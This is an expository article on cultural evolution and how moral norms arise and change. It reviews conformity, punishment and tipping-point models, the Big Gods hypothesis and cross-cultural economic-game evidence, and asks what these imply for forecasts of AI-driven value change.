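# Cultural evolution, the emergence of moral norms, and forecasts of value change driven by AI

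## Moral norms, cultural evolution and the question about AI

Moral codes differ between societies and change over time. Smoking in public without asking was ordinary within living memory and is now unacceptable in many countries. Over longer periods, whole populations have changed their minds about slavery, divorce and the treatment of animals. Anthropologists, psychologists, historians and economists have tried to explain such changes by changes in how many people lived under one government, how they made a living, and what tools they had for keeping records and dealing with strangers. Much of this work is called cultural evolution. It has recently been applied to the practical question of whether we can infer how AI will change our moral codes from how the size of societies and their tools changed moral codes in the past. The entry on cultural evolution in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive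 Science lists the influence of AI among the field's open questions, along with whether AI amounts to a third form of evolution beside the genetic and the cultural.

Past changes in moral norms can inform forecasts about AI only if several conditions hold. Moral norms and the scale of societies must have changed together, and the evidence for this must be reliable. Growth in scale or new tools must have caused the moral change, because the forecasts assume that AI will change values. AI must also resemble the earlier cause in whatever respect produced the change.

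### The basic terms

A moral norm is a shared rule about right and wrong conduct that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to sanction those who break it. One example is the rule against breaking promises. Someone who borrows a friend's car and returns it a day late without a word will not go to jail, but the friend will complain to them and to mutual friends. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts such reactions as enforcement, along with disapproving looks, ostracism and physical violence. The expectations distinguish a norm from a common habit. *Social Norms* (2011), in the same encyclopedia, gives the example of tooth brushing, which nearly everybody does in the morning and which does not depend on whether others do it.

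Some theorists reserve the word "moral" for rules that a person has internalized and would keep whatever anyone else did. The word "partly" in the definition allows for such rules but does not require that a rule be internalized. This is the only practical choice for historical work, because the sources often record a rule and its penalty but seldom record why people obeyed it.

People can also follow a norm they privately reject because of what they expect from others. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's example of female genital cutting in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, where the practice is widespread although surveys find low support for it. People who privately reject it may not know that their neighbours do too, and they expect to suffer if they are the first to stop. Bicchieri calls this pluralistic ignorance. An opinion survey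 and a record of practice from the same place and year can therefore support opposite conclusions about the moral code there.

The word "moral" describes a norm without praising it. In *Religion and Morality*, McKay and Whitehouse (2014) complain that researchers on religion keep equating morality with niceness, even though people do many harsh things on moral grounds. Punishing a criminal is not nice, for example, and torture can stabilize a group's norms. So a finding that some kind of society has stricter or more widely shared moral norms would not show that its members are kinder.

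Cultural evolution is change over time in the frequency of beliefs and practices that people learn from one another. For example, a cook learns dozens of recipes over the years, finds most of them too fussy or too bland, and keeps a few. Children and guests see and copy those few, so their share of the town's dinners grows although nobody planned it. "Evolution" here does not imply progress. Early twentieth-century social scientists dropped the idea partly because they thought it implied a fixed ladder of stages, which the modern theory does not.

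Fracchia and Lewontin raise a more serious objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) reviews. They hold that culture has no real counterpart to biological reproduction or natural selection, and that each cultural change needs its own historical explanation. Most researchers in the field have responded by claiming less. They count how common a belief or practice is, model how individuals pick it up, and work out what follows for the population, without supposing that ideas copy themselves the way genes do. That seems a fair reply on method, but it does less to answer the worry that each change needs its own explanation, which applies with some force to forecasts about a technology that has no close precedent.

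Value change is any change in what a population holds to be right, important or worth protecting. For example, parents in a country might once have valued obedience in a child above independence, and now value independence more. Van de Poel uses the example of the contraceptive pill and sexual morality, and calls the pill's effect "alleged". Both clearly changed in the same years, but the claim that the pill caused the change in morality needs an argument.

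Value drift is a change in a society's values that nobody chose or endorsed in advance. It differs from deliberate change, as when campaigners set out to win people over and succeed. For example, when mobile phones spread, people who failed to answer a call began to owe the caller an explanation, though no legislature or movement had asked for a norm of constant reachability. (AI researchers also use "value drift" for changes in a model's own values, a separate subject.) Norms about AI could arise deliberately or through drift. *Social norm change* (Andrighetto, Gavrilets and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an argument by Baronchelli that such norms might come from a formal authority, from an informal one, or from the bottom up with no one in charge, which is where one would look for drift.

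A coordination technology is a tool or system that changes how people inform, monitor, pay or organise one another. Examples include writing, money, printing and AI. A smaller example is the star rating on an online marketplace, which lets buyers trust sellers they will never meet and punish those who cheat them by warning later buyers. Coordination technologies can affect moral norms because these norms consist largely of expectations and sanctions, and the technologies change what people can know about each other and how they can respond.

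### Four parts of a moral code

The question "Did morality change?" is too coarse to test. McKay and Whitehouse compare "religion" and "morality" to constellations, patterns that observers have drawn around unrelated stars, and they urge researchers to break both into parts before asking what causes what. The history of moral codes can be studied in four parts: the content of the code (which acts are wrong), its scope (who is protected), its enforcement (who watches and punishes) and the ranking of its values (which one gives way when two conflict).

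A moral norm's scope and enforcement can change while its content stays the same. In a small village, the rule against theft may cover the neighbours' goods but hardly apply to a passing pedlar's, and the neighbours enforce it themselves. In a modern city, the rule covers everybody's goods, and enforcement relies on the police and shop cameras. A researcher who compared only the wording of the rule would miss both changes.

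Content and enforcement can vary separately across societies as well. In *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023) coded the two separately, using ethnographic documents on 131 mostly non-industrial societies. They recorded whether offences concerning adultery, religion, food, rape or cowardice in war were punished, and whether the penalty affected the offender's reputation, body or property, or was death. Two societies that agree adultery is wrong may still differ over whether to punish it with gossip or execution, and grouping them together as "societies that condemn adultery" would hide this difference in how they treat offenders.

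Psychologists usually discuss the scope of moral concern in terms of the moral circle, the philosopher Peter Singer's image for the boundary around those who deserve moral consideration. *The developmental origins of moral concern* describes societies extending moral rights, over recent generations, to more human groups, to certain animals and to parts of the natural environment. Early studies treated everyone and everything as either inside or outside the circle. The Moral Expansiveness Scale, a questionnaire that *Moral expansiveness short form* aims to shorten, instead measures degrees of moral concern, from a bare acknowledgement of basic rights up to obligations that override everything else. Degrees matter for historical claims because a group can gain or lose much protection without crossing the boundary.

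Values are broader than norms. According to the European Social Survey (2023), norms usually refer to specific actions or situations, whereas a value such as honesty applies at work, at home and in politics, and people rank their values by importance. Two populations may therefore both honour loyalty and honesty but disagree about whether a man should testify against his brother.

Researchers disagree about how much can change besides the ranking of values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that there are ten basic values, the same everywhere, and that only their relative importance can shift. Van de Poel contrasts this with a more sociological view, in which new values can arise, old ones can change their meaning, and the number of people who hold them can rise or fall. A forecaster who accepts Schwartz's view needs to consider only how AI might reorder the ten values, while one who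 accepts the sociological view must also allow for a new value that has no name yet and that no current survey measures.

The best-known historical test case mainly concerns enforcement. It is moralizing supernatural punishment (MSP), the belief that gods, spirits or impersonal forces such as karma punish or reward people for how they treat one another. This belief adds a supernatural watcher and judge. The date when MSP first appeared in a region does not show which acts people thought the god cared about, or whether injuring a foreigner was one of them.

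### Three causal stories

In this comparison, researchers measure a society's size by its sociopolitical complexity, which combines its population, territory, hierarchy, government, infrastructure, record-keeping and exchange. If societies that score high on this measure also tend to have MSP, the link could have arisen in three simple ways.

The Big Gods hypothesis is that moralizing religion contributed to the success of increasingly large-scale societies (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*). *Gods are watching and so what?* describes the mechanism as fear. People who believe that a god monitors and punishes wrongdoing behave better when no human is looking, so strangers can cooperate in groups too large for gossip alone to police.

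Growth may instead have changed the moral beliefs. *Material security, life history, and moralistic religions* describes the suggestion that moralistic gods "developed and spread as a response to that complexity". On this account, a society first grows for some other reason, such as good harvests or conquest. Its members then live among strangers, and punishing wrongdoers personally takes effort and is sometimes dangerous. A belief that the gods will punish them reduces this burden, so it spreads under these conditions.

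The remaining possibility is that a third factor drove both social scale and belief in punishing gods, and that neither had much effect on the other. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, names warfare between groups, supported by the resources available to them, as a candidate. War might have this effect because a people under constant threat needs more soldiers and a government to supply them, and also has a use for beliefs that discourage desertion and theft from comrades.

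More than one of these explanations can be true. A society might grow through trade, come to believe in a punishing god as a result, and then grow further because of that belief. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* reviews candidate causes of complexity, including population growth, information processing, moralizing gods and environmental risk, and concludes that no single one could be responsible. The order of events is some help in choosing between explanations. If MSP regularly appeared centuries after a society had reached its full size, it could hardly have caused the growth. But order is weaker evidence than it looks, because a third factor may affect one thing quickly and the other slowly, so that the first precedes the second without causing it.

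The choice among these explanations matters a great deal for a forecast about AI. The forecaster starts with a change in tools, and perhaps in the scale on which people deal with one another, and asks how it will affect morals. The Big Gods hypothesis instead uses morals to explain the scale of cooperation. If it were true and complete, it might help predict which societies will manage to cooperate on a new scale, given their existing morals, but it would give no reason to expect a new tool to alter those morals.

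The second story has the right direction but is incomplete, because AI does not enlarge a population the way conquest does. The forecaster has to identify which part of population growth changed moral norms (perhaps more dealings with strangers, or the failure of gossip to keep order) and then show that AI changes that same part.

The third story supports a parallel with AI only if AI acts on the common cause. If war between groups drove both scale and belief, then AI affects morals to the extent that it changes war between groups, and a forecast built on chatbots and office software is based on the wrong variable. If the common cause was a coordination technology such as record-keeping, the case for a parallel is much stronger.

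Van de Poel's caution applies to every version. He argues that there are no general laws of value change and that no prime mover, including technology, determines it in all cases. Research can find recurring mechanisms, but researchers can't assume that a familiar mechanism is at work in a new case, or that it is the only one. If he is right, forecasters can use history to identify possible mechanisms, but not to determine which ones will operate in a new case.

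### Seshat, and why societies are hard to count

Much of the argument over these stories now draws on Seshat: Global History Databank, a project founded in 2011 in which researchers and consulting historians code information about past societies, from the Neolithic to the early modern period, for statistical analysis. Because Seshat follows societies through time, researchers can use it to study whether moral beliefs or social complexity came first. They have disagreed sharply about the answer since 2019. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works in cliodynamics, the field that builds and tests mathematical models of history, and found that about 30 percent engage with Seshat.

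The societies in such a database are not all independent cases, because neighbouring or related societies share traits through borrowing or descent. Tonga and Tuvalu, for example, lie more than 1,500 kilometres apart, but Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, point out that the two share similar languages and customs, which both inherited from a common Polynesian population over a thousand years ago. A researcher who found that both societies had powerful chiefs and feared a punishing spirit might count them as two confirmations that these traits go together. But if the ancestral population already had both traits, the combination arose only once and both societies inherited it.

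The Victorian scientist Francis Galton raised this difficulty, now known as Galton's problem. In *Parasites and politics*, Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018) point out that an analysis that ignores it assumes the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe.

Claessens and colleagues simulated data for 236 nations in which two traits had no causal connection, but each tended to be similar in nearby countries. An ordinary regression should produce a false link in about 5 percent of runs. It produced one in up to 77 percent when both traits were strongly clustered, and in 36 percent when the clustering followed shared ancestry instead of distance. Under strong spatial clustering, common remedies such as controlling for latitude still left the error rate above 50 percent. Of 50 highly cited articles on cultural values, only 8 percent included any analysis that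 controlled for the problem.

Choosing societies that are far apart helps only a little. Anthropologists built the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 cultures, for that purpose, but Bromham and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that around half of its variables still cluster by descent or location. Religion is especially difficult because missionaries and conquerors have spread the same few moralizing faiths to many societies. Twenty kingdoms that converted to one faith take up twenty rows in a table but may reflect a single invention. A database that follows the same regions over centuries adds another kind of dependence, since a society usually inherits many of its gods from the previous society in that region.

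## How models explain the rise and replacement of moral norms

If societies inherit most of their norms, a theory of moral change has to explain both why a norm can last for centuries and how another replaces it. Researchers in cultural evolution study this with small mathematical models that each isolate a process, such as copying other people or avoiding punishment. The models leave out nearly everything about real societies, but their simplicity lets anyone check what follows from a given assumption.

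### Copying the majority

Suppose 60 percent of adults follow a norm, such as that hunters must share their meat. If each child copies one adult chosen at random, about 60 percent of the children will follow it too, and the norm's frequency will change only by chance. Conformist learners are more likely to adopt the most common option than its share of the population would predict, so more than 60 percent of them will follow the norm.

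The standard version comes from a 1985 book by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the field, and the online tutorial *Model 5* derives it step by step. Each learner looks at three adults and copies them if they all agree. If two of the three follow the norm, the learner adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3. If only one does, the probability is 1/3 − D/3. The number D is the strength of conformity: at D = 0 learners copy without bias, and at D = 1 they always side with the majority of their three. Weighting each combination of adults by how often it occurs gives the norm's share in the next generation:

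p' = p + Dp(1−p)(2p−1)

The last bracket is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. With D = 0.3 and p = 0.6, the change is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0144, so the norm's share rises to 0.6144. With p = 0.4, the change has the same size and the opposite sign, so the share falls to 0.3856. After ten generations, the norm's share is about 83 percent in the first population and 17 percent in the second. After twenty, it is about 99 percent and 1 percent. Members of both populations learn in the same way, but the populations end up with opposite norms because they started with different shares. A population at exactly one half would stay there, but any small change in the share would send it towards everyone or no one holding the norm.

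Even weak conformity makes the initially most common trait universal. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a different formula, in which an exponent of 1 means unbiased copying, and an exponent of 1.1 is enough to produce this effect.

*Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* (Denton, Liberman and Feldman, 2022) extended the model to any number of variants and showed that the most common one at the start takes over, even if fewer than half the population hold it. For example, if three rules about divorce have 40, 35 and 25 percent support, the rule with 40 percent takes over. But a researcher who grouped the other two together would put 40 percent against 60 in the two-option formula and predict that the same rule dies out. The forecast therefore depends on which alternatives people distinguish when they copy, and historical sources seldom record that.

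Researchers have not settled how often people learn this way. Conformity should produce an S-shaped curve when researchers plot the chance of adopting a trait against how common it is. Denton and colleagues recount a dispute over this test. Acerbi and colleagues argued that other kinds of copying could produce the same curve, but Smaldino and colleagues then reran the simulations with different assumptions and found that conformity was much more likely to be the cause. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, reviews experiments in which people deciding whether to cooperate seldom conformed in this sense and tended to copy whoever had earned the most. This evidence suggests that the formula is a safer guide to norms that are easy to follow, such as forms of greeting, than to norms that require a sacrifice.

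The model also can't explain how a new norm gets started, because every new norm is rare at first and conformity works against rare norms. Something else has to make it the most common norm, such as an obvious advantage, a wave of migrants who already follow it, or luck. Luck matters most in small groups. *Model 5* has no payoffs, but *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* adds them, in simulated groups of 30 choosing between two conventions. Without conformity, chance events often switched a group from the higher-payoff convention to the lower-payoff one. Conformity made the higher-payoff convention more secure once most of the group followed it.

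### When obeying pays

Copying models of the simplest kind ignore temptation. A rule against theft asks people to give up something they want, and some will break it however many of their neighbours keep it. The simplest account of compliance treats people as calculating. They obey when

chance of detection × sanction > cost of obeying

If obeying a norm means giving up 2 units and the sanction for breaking it is 5, obeying is the better choice only when the chance of detection exceeds 2/5, or 0.4. In a village where neighbours notice 60 percent of thefts, a thief gains 2 but has an expected loss of 0.6 × 5 = 3, so people leave each other's goods alone. In an anonymous city where the chance of detection is 0.1, the expected loss is only 0.5, so a thief can expect to come out ahead.

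The city can close the gap by leaving detection at 0.1 and raising the sanction above 20, which is the reasoning behind hanging thieves where constables are few. It can also raise detection. A police force that catches half of all thieves brings the expected loss to 2.5. A sensor network that detects 90 percent brings it to 4.5, and the city could then halve the penalty and still deter theft. Belief in a watching god can have the same effect as better detection, because thieves respond to the chance of detection they expect. Someone who is certain that a god sees every theft and imposes a penalty of 5 behaves as if detection were 1. Conscience can also deter theft, since a person whose guilt would outweigh 1.5 units of gain obeys even in the unpoliced city.

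Each of these remedies tends to enforce other things besides the rule against theft. A god may also care about diet and sacrifice. Police enforce the rules of whoever pays them, and sensors pick up only the acts their builders designed them to detect. Growth in scale therefore creates an enforcement problem without determining which moral code solves it. The inequality has no term for the content of the rule, so it applies equally to "do not steal" and "do not marry outside your caste". An argument that larger societies lead to one particular morality must explain the content of that morality some other way.

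### Punishment can hold almost any rule in place

Punishing wrongdoers burdens the punisher, and Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that it provides a public good, which others can enjoy without contributing. People who follow the rule but don't punish violators therefore do better than those who do both. If their behaviour spreads, punishment disappears, and so does compliance. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls this the second-order free rider problem.

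Boyd and Richerson offered a solution in their 1992 paper "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups". Sripada describes their model in *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems*. A large number of players meet repeatedly, and every meeting has two stages. Each player first cooperates or defects, and can then punish any other player, losing k to inflict a harm h. Suppose nearly everybody follows a strategy of cooperating, punishing those who defect, and punishing those who fail to punish. Anyone who defects or fails to punish then loses more than they save. For example, if a villager would lose 1 by confronting a thief but 5 from the neighbours' anger at shirking, even a selfish villager confronts the thief. No rare alternative strategy does better, even in a very large group.

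The words "or anything else" in the title matter most for the history of morality, because the reasoning doesn't require the first stage to be about cooperation. Sripada replaces "cooperate" and "defect" with "comply" and "violate", which can apply to any rule, and argues that the outcome is probably still stable if the punishment is severe enough. A group can uphold a duty to share meat in this way, or a food taboo, or a rule that burdens women and leaves the group as a whole no better off. Sripada notes that ethnographers have documented many harmful norms, and thinks the model naturally explains why moral codes vary so much between groups. The long survival of a norm is therefore poor evidence that it benefits a society.

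An older explanation of compliance relies on reciprocity, in which people cooperate with those who cooperate and withdraw from those who don't. This works well between two people but badly in larger groups. If ten people agree to cooperate only as long as all the others do, and one defects, the other nine must stop cooperating, which harms them as much as the defector. Punishment can target the defector alone. Sripada adds that people are also known to punish. When someone takes more than their share from a common watering hole, the neighbours call the person greedy, shut them out or hit them, rather than overdrawing in retaliation.

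The solution does not explain who punishes people for failing to punish non-punishers. Sripada concedes that nobody knows whether the model needs an endless series of such duties. The problem is limited because higher-order punishment is called for only after a violation and a whole series of failures to respond. Such occasions are rare, so a shirker saves very little, and even a weak tendency to copy the majority can keep people punishing. Henrich and Boyd proposed conformist learning as a stabiliser for this reason. People may also be readier to punish than the models assume. According to the review *Punishment*, people in laboratory games pay to punish others even when nobody is watching and they will never meet the offender again, though researchers disagree about why.

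### Competition between groups

If punishment can stabilise any norm, it is puzzling that so many moral codes are at least moderately useful to the people who live under them. One proposed explanation is cultural group selection. In the version closest to the 1992 model, groups first settle, partly by chance, on different stable norms. Groups with more useful norms then grow faster, conquer their neighbours, attract migrants or are copied by other groups, so their norms spread.

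Suppose people in one valley punish anyone who skips work on the irrigation ditch, and people in another punish anyone who eats eels. Both norms are stable because nobody gains by breaking the local rule. During a run of dry years, the valley with the ditch feeds more people, and families from the other valley move there or dig their own ditches. The norm of working on the ditch therefore spreads across the region. Group competition could hardly spread genes this way, because migration soon erases genetic differences between groups, whereas cultural differences persist when migrants adopt the local norms.

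Smith regards part of the evidence for such competition as irrefutable. Larger and better organised groups have displaced smaller ones throughout history, as when farmers replaced hunter-gatherers. But the winners also had more people and better tools, so their victories don't show how much their norms contributed.

The main objection is that the theory misdescribes how individuals respond to norms. In its early versions, people conform to their group's norms even at their own expense, which would keep a self-sacrificing group from filling up with free riders. Smith finds little support for this. In the economic games he reviews, players who could learn from others copied the most successful players, who were also the most selfish, and cooperation often fell as a result. People also don't always follow their stated norms. Among the Mukogodo of Kenya, the stated norm is to prefer sons, but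 parents invest more in their daughters. Smith argues that, where they can, people judge and redesign norms to suit their own interests rather than simply absorbing them.

Boyd replies, in a passage Smith quotes, that the theory concerns selection among social arrangements that are each already stable and does not require anyone to be an altruist. Inside each group, punishment makes it in each person's own interest to obey. Competition between groups then determines which arrangements spread.

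That answers the complaint about self-sacrifice, but it answers the point about design less well. If people can redesign their norms, a group can bargain its way to a useful rule within a few years, without a rival group failing first, and a powerful faction can get a rule that mainly benefits itself. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* also challenges the need for competition between groups. Punishers can benefit directly when a free rider starts to contribute, and according to the paper's subtitle, "modest punishment can recruit much cooperation".

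The two accounts call for different forecasts. If competition between groups mainly determines which norms spread, a forecaster should ask which norms help a group grow or win. If deliberate design matters more, the forecaster should ask who can write the rules and what they want. The second question looks more useful for changes over a few decades, since whole societies seldom displace one another that quickly. Smith also describes a version of the theory, held by Turchin and others, in which costly institutions last only while groups compete, especially through war. On that view, a long peace would weaken these institutions, whereas norms sustained by punishment within the group would survive.

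### Committed minorities

None of this explains how people abandon a norm that nearly everyone follows and enforces. One possibility is that a small group refuses to go along until the rest give way. Estimates of how large the group must be have ranged from 10 percent of the population in simulations of language to 30 or 40 percent in studies of women in organisations. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* by varying the size of the minority.

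Researchers recruited 194 people online and randomly divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software randomly paired the members of a group and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choices and their partners', and didn't know how big the group was, but every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used the same alternative name.

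The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25 percent of one group and 25 to 31 percent of the other. In the groups with the smaller minorities, on average only 6 percent of the ordinary players were using the new name by the last round. Most ordinary players switched in all five groups with the larger minorities, and in most of those groups 72 to 100 percent did. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more member than the minority that failed. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent.

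Under the conformist formula with D = 0.3, a minority of 25 percent would shrink to about 22 percent in one generation. The confederates won with the same share because they never switched, so the other players kept encountering the new name. Centola and colleagues' model assumes that ordinary players remember roughly their last dozen encounters and choose the name that would have earned them the most in those encounters. The model correctly predicted 80 percent of the players' choices and put the tipping point in a large population at 24.3 percent.

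The tipping point is much lower under a different learning rule. Suppose a minority, making up a share C of a very large population, never changes its mind, and everyone else copies by the conformist formula. The minority eventually converts everyone if C/(1−C) is greater than D/8. That takes a minority of about 4 percent when D = 0.3 and about 11 percent when D = 1. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 percent to be a universal value.

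The experiment also lacked much of what makes a norm moral. No player thought a name was morally wrong, and none would lose a livelihood or a privilege if the group changed it. The players could not expel the confederates or punish them for dissent, as neighbours would in Boyd and Richerson's model. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, biasing people towards the established convention only slightly increased the size of the minority needed to change it. But the researchers assumed the size of that bias, and nobody has measured the equivalent for, say, rules about marriage. The study is good evidence that tipping points can occur among real people, but weak evidence about how many campaigners are needed to change a moral norm.

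The mechanism requires actors who persist, whether or not they are sincere. Centola and colleagues point out that governments and organisations can plant such actors online, and they cite research on anonymous commentators working for the Chinese government.

### What the models imply for forecasts

When a process has several stable outcomes, the average outcome is a bad forecast. *Model 5* includes a simulation of 1,000 people, half of whom follow a norm at the start, with conformity at full strength. Over ten runs, the average share of followers stays near 50 percent, but some runs end with everybody following the norm and the others with nobody following it. A forecast of 50 percent would therefore be wrong for every run. A better forecast would list the possible end states and give each a probability.

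A long period of stability is also weak evidence that a norm will last. In the naming experiment, an observer who counted only what ordinary players did would have seen almost no change with a minority of 21 percent, and little reason to expect that a few more confederates could convert most of the group. To predict that shift, the observer would have needed to know how many people were committed to the alternative. For a moral norm, it would also help to know how many people privately reject it and how likely they think others are to punish them for breaking it.

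How abruptly a norm can fail depends on who enforces it. In the village example, people do better by being honest only if the chance of detecting a thief exceeds 0.4. If only villagers who keep the norm report thieves, that chance is 0.6 multiplied by the share of villagers who keep it. When 80 percent keep it, the chance is 0.48 and honesty is the better choice. When 60 percent keep it, the chance is 0.36, so more people steal, fewer report, and the norm collapses. The tipping point is two thirds. A famine that pushed the village below it could destroy the norm, and a good harvest the next year would not bring the norm back. If police or sensors do the detecting, the chance of getting caught no longer depends on how many neighbours are honest, and this tipping point disappears. New enforcement technology can therefore change how fragile a norm is as well as how many people obey it.

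The content of the future norm is the hardest thing to predict. In models of conformity it depends on which rule was most common at the start, and in models of punishment it depends on which rule people already enforce. Someone who knew only that detection was about to rise from 0.1 to 0.9 could reasonably predict that people would break fewer of the enforced rules, but to predict which rules those would be, they would also need to know the society's existing norms and who would control the sanctions.

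## Moralizing gods and cooperation among strangers

The Big Gods hypothesis is that fear of punishing gods helped societies grow large. Its best-known advocate is Ara Norenzayan, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia. Parts of the hypothesis concern the psychology of living people, so researchers have tested them by having believers play games for money.

### The argument, step by step

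The hypothesis starts from the human tendency to attribute beliefs and desires to things around us, which perhaps evolved because missing a leopard was more dangerous than mistaking the wind for one. *Morality and the Gods* (Purzycki, 2025) reviews research that treats gods and spirits as by-products of this tendency. On this view, people evolved to infer what others think and want, and this ability also makes the idea of a god easy to learn and remember.

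Two experiments that Purzycki describes show that people imagine these gods as humanlike. In one, Christians who said that God perceives everything read a story in which God admires a colourful rock until a stampede covers it with dust. When they recalled the story, they suggested that the dust had blocked God's view. In the other, people answered questions about what God, Santa Claus, an all-seeing police state or an all-knowing alien species would know. They answered faster when asked about someone's conduct, such as stealing a car, than about other facts, such as someone's heart rate, although each being supposedly knew everything.

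If people think of gods in this way, most societies should have gods with some interest in human conduct. The second step is that the gods' powers vary, and some communities come to believe in one who sees more and punishes harder. Third, believers expect this god to catch them if they cheat, so they treat strangers of the same faith more fairly. Fourth, communities whose members can trust strangers are able to trade, farm and fight on a larger scale, so they outcompete their neighbours. Finally, the winners' god spreads through conquest, conversion and imitation.

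A psychologist could confirm the third step without showing that any kingdom ever grew because of it. The last two steps need historical evidence.

In the early version of the hypothesis, moralizing gods started the growth of large societies. Scientific American's *Complex Societies Evolved without Belief in All-Powerful Deity* summarizes the idea as saying that big gods "drive and sustain" the evolution of big societies. In the later version, the gods mainly sustained growth that farming, war or trade may have started, by keeping cheating from breaking up a large population. *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project*, by Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues (2016), is closer to the later version. The researchers treat morally concerned, punitive and all-knowing gods as one factor among several, and expect such gods and wider cooperation to have developed together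 gradually.

The early version predicts that moralizing gods came before the main growth in the scale of societies, and it is wrong if they regularly came after. The later version allows a society to be large before its gods start punishing theft, but predicts that societies with such gods last longer or grow further than those without them. The later version is much harder to refute, because when two things develop together over centuries, either may appear first in the surviving records.

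### Other explanations for moralizing gods

Several researchers accept that moralizing gods and large societies tend to go together but explain the gods differently. Baumard and colleagues (2015) point to rising affluence. They collected economic and social data on northern and central China, the Ganges plain and the eastern Mediterranean over the three thousand years up to about 1 CE. Most of the early world religions came from these regions. Dunbar (2023), in *Why did doctrinal religions first appear in the Northern Subtropical Zone?*, reports that the measure that changed most was energy production per person, estimated from farm output. The proposed reason is that people who are sure of their next meal can be more patient and restrained, and are drawn to religions that praise these qualities. Moralizing religion would then follow prosperity whether or not it made anyone more cooperative.

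Botero and colleagues (2014) point to ecological risk instead. Dunbar reports that they studied nearly 600 societies and found that belief in gods who support a moral code was more common where resources were scarce and the climate was unstable, and also where societies were complex or kept animals. People who face bad years need their neighbours' help, so they benefit from beliefs that discourage hoarding.

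Baumard and colleagues link moralizing gods to plenty, while Botero and colleagues link them to scarcity. Both patterns may be real, because the first study followed a few rich civilizations through time and the second compared hundreds of societies, many of them small. If so, neither account describes a general law.

Peoples and Marlowe (2012) found moralizing high gods mainly among herding peoples. (A high god is one who created or governs the world.) A plausible reason is that herds are easier to steal than land, and herders often live too far apart to guard each other's animals. Herding could also explain some of the pattern in Botero and colleagues' data.

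Dunbar argues that large communities hold together mainly through religious rituals, which trigger the brain's endorphin system and so create a feeling of belonging. Religious communes in nineteenth-century America lasted about ten times as long as secular ones. However, the religious communes also started out about three times as large, and the comparison can't separate the effect of ritual from the effect of fearing God.

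Léo Fitouchi and colleagues depart further from the Big Gods hypothesis. They see moralizing religion as a folk technology for mutual policing. People who want others to behave better, and think fear of a god will help, spread belief in one and demand signs of it. Parents do the same on a small scale when they tell a child that Santa Claus keeps a list of naughty children. The belief can spread this way without competition between groups, and even if it has no effect on anyone's conduct, because people only need to think it works.

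The Big Gods hypothesis, by contrast, fails if the belief has no effect on conduct. This makes experiments on believers' behaviour especially informative.

### Thirty coins and a die

In 2013, Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues ran such a test with 591 people at eight sites. The players included Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Hindu villagers in Mauritius, fishing families at the mouth of the Amazon and residents of Kyzyl, a city in southern Siberia. At each site, the researchers first interviewed people about their gods and picked the god who seemed most moralistic, punitive and knowledgeable.

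Each player then sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. One cup belonged to the player, and the other to an anonymous person of the same religion in a distant town or village. For each coin, the player mentally chose a cup and rolled the die. The coin was supposed to go into the chosen cup if one colour came up, and into the other cup if the other colour did. In a second game, one cup belonged to a local believer and the other to a distant one. The total at stake was about a day's wage, except among the Hadza, who played for maize.

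Nobody could catch an individual cheat, because only the player knew which cup they had chosen. But honest players would leave an average of 15 coins in each cup, so a group that left fewer to distant strangers must have cheated. As the researchers had predicted, people who said their moralistic god knew about and punished mistreatment of others played more fairly towards distant believers.

In *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019) extended the work to 2,228 people, including the original 591. They added a simpler game, in which players divided ten coins between two cups as they liked. They also added rounds in which one cup belonged to a member of another religion. They averaged the answers to four yes-or-no questions into a score from 0, for a god who neither watches nor punishes, to 1, for a god who does both.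 The table gives the estimated effect of moving from 0 to 1, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Choice of recipient | Dice game: odds ratio for a coin going to the second recipient | Free division: extra coins, out of ten, for the second recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Self or distant believer | 1.26 (1.06 to 1.49) | 1.25 (0.25 to 2.24) |
| Local or distant believer | 1.22 (1.03 to 1.45) | 0.89 (0.07 to 1.70) |
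| Self or member of another religion | 1.08 (0.79 to 1.49) | 1.23 (0.08 to 2.39) |
| Distant believer or member of another religion | 0.90 (0.66 to 1.24) | −0.33 (−1.20 to 0.54) |

An odds ratio of 1.26 means that a player who would otherwise leave 13 of the 30 coins to a distant believer would leave between 14 and 15. This modest change removes most of the cheating. Belief in a god who rewards people, attitudes to the police and, in general, belief in a less moralistic local god had no such effect. The comparison with local gods was not quite fair, however, because the distant players followed the moralizing god's religion but did not necessarily know the local god.

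The results for members of other religions are much less clear. The dice game showed no reliable effect. In the free division, the extra 1.23 coins was distinguishable from zero only when the researchers controlled for how close players felt to the other group. Belief in a more watchful god tended to go with more coins for outsiders at Christian sites and fewer at other sites, but the samples were too small for firm conclusions. The evidence therefore supports wider fair treatment among fellow believers, but it is unclear whether this extends to people of other religions.

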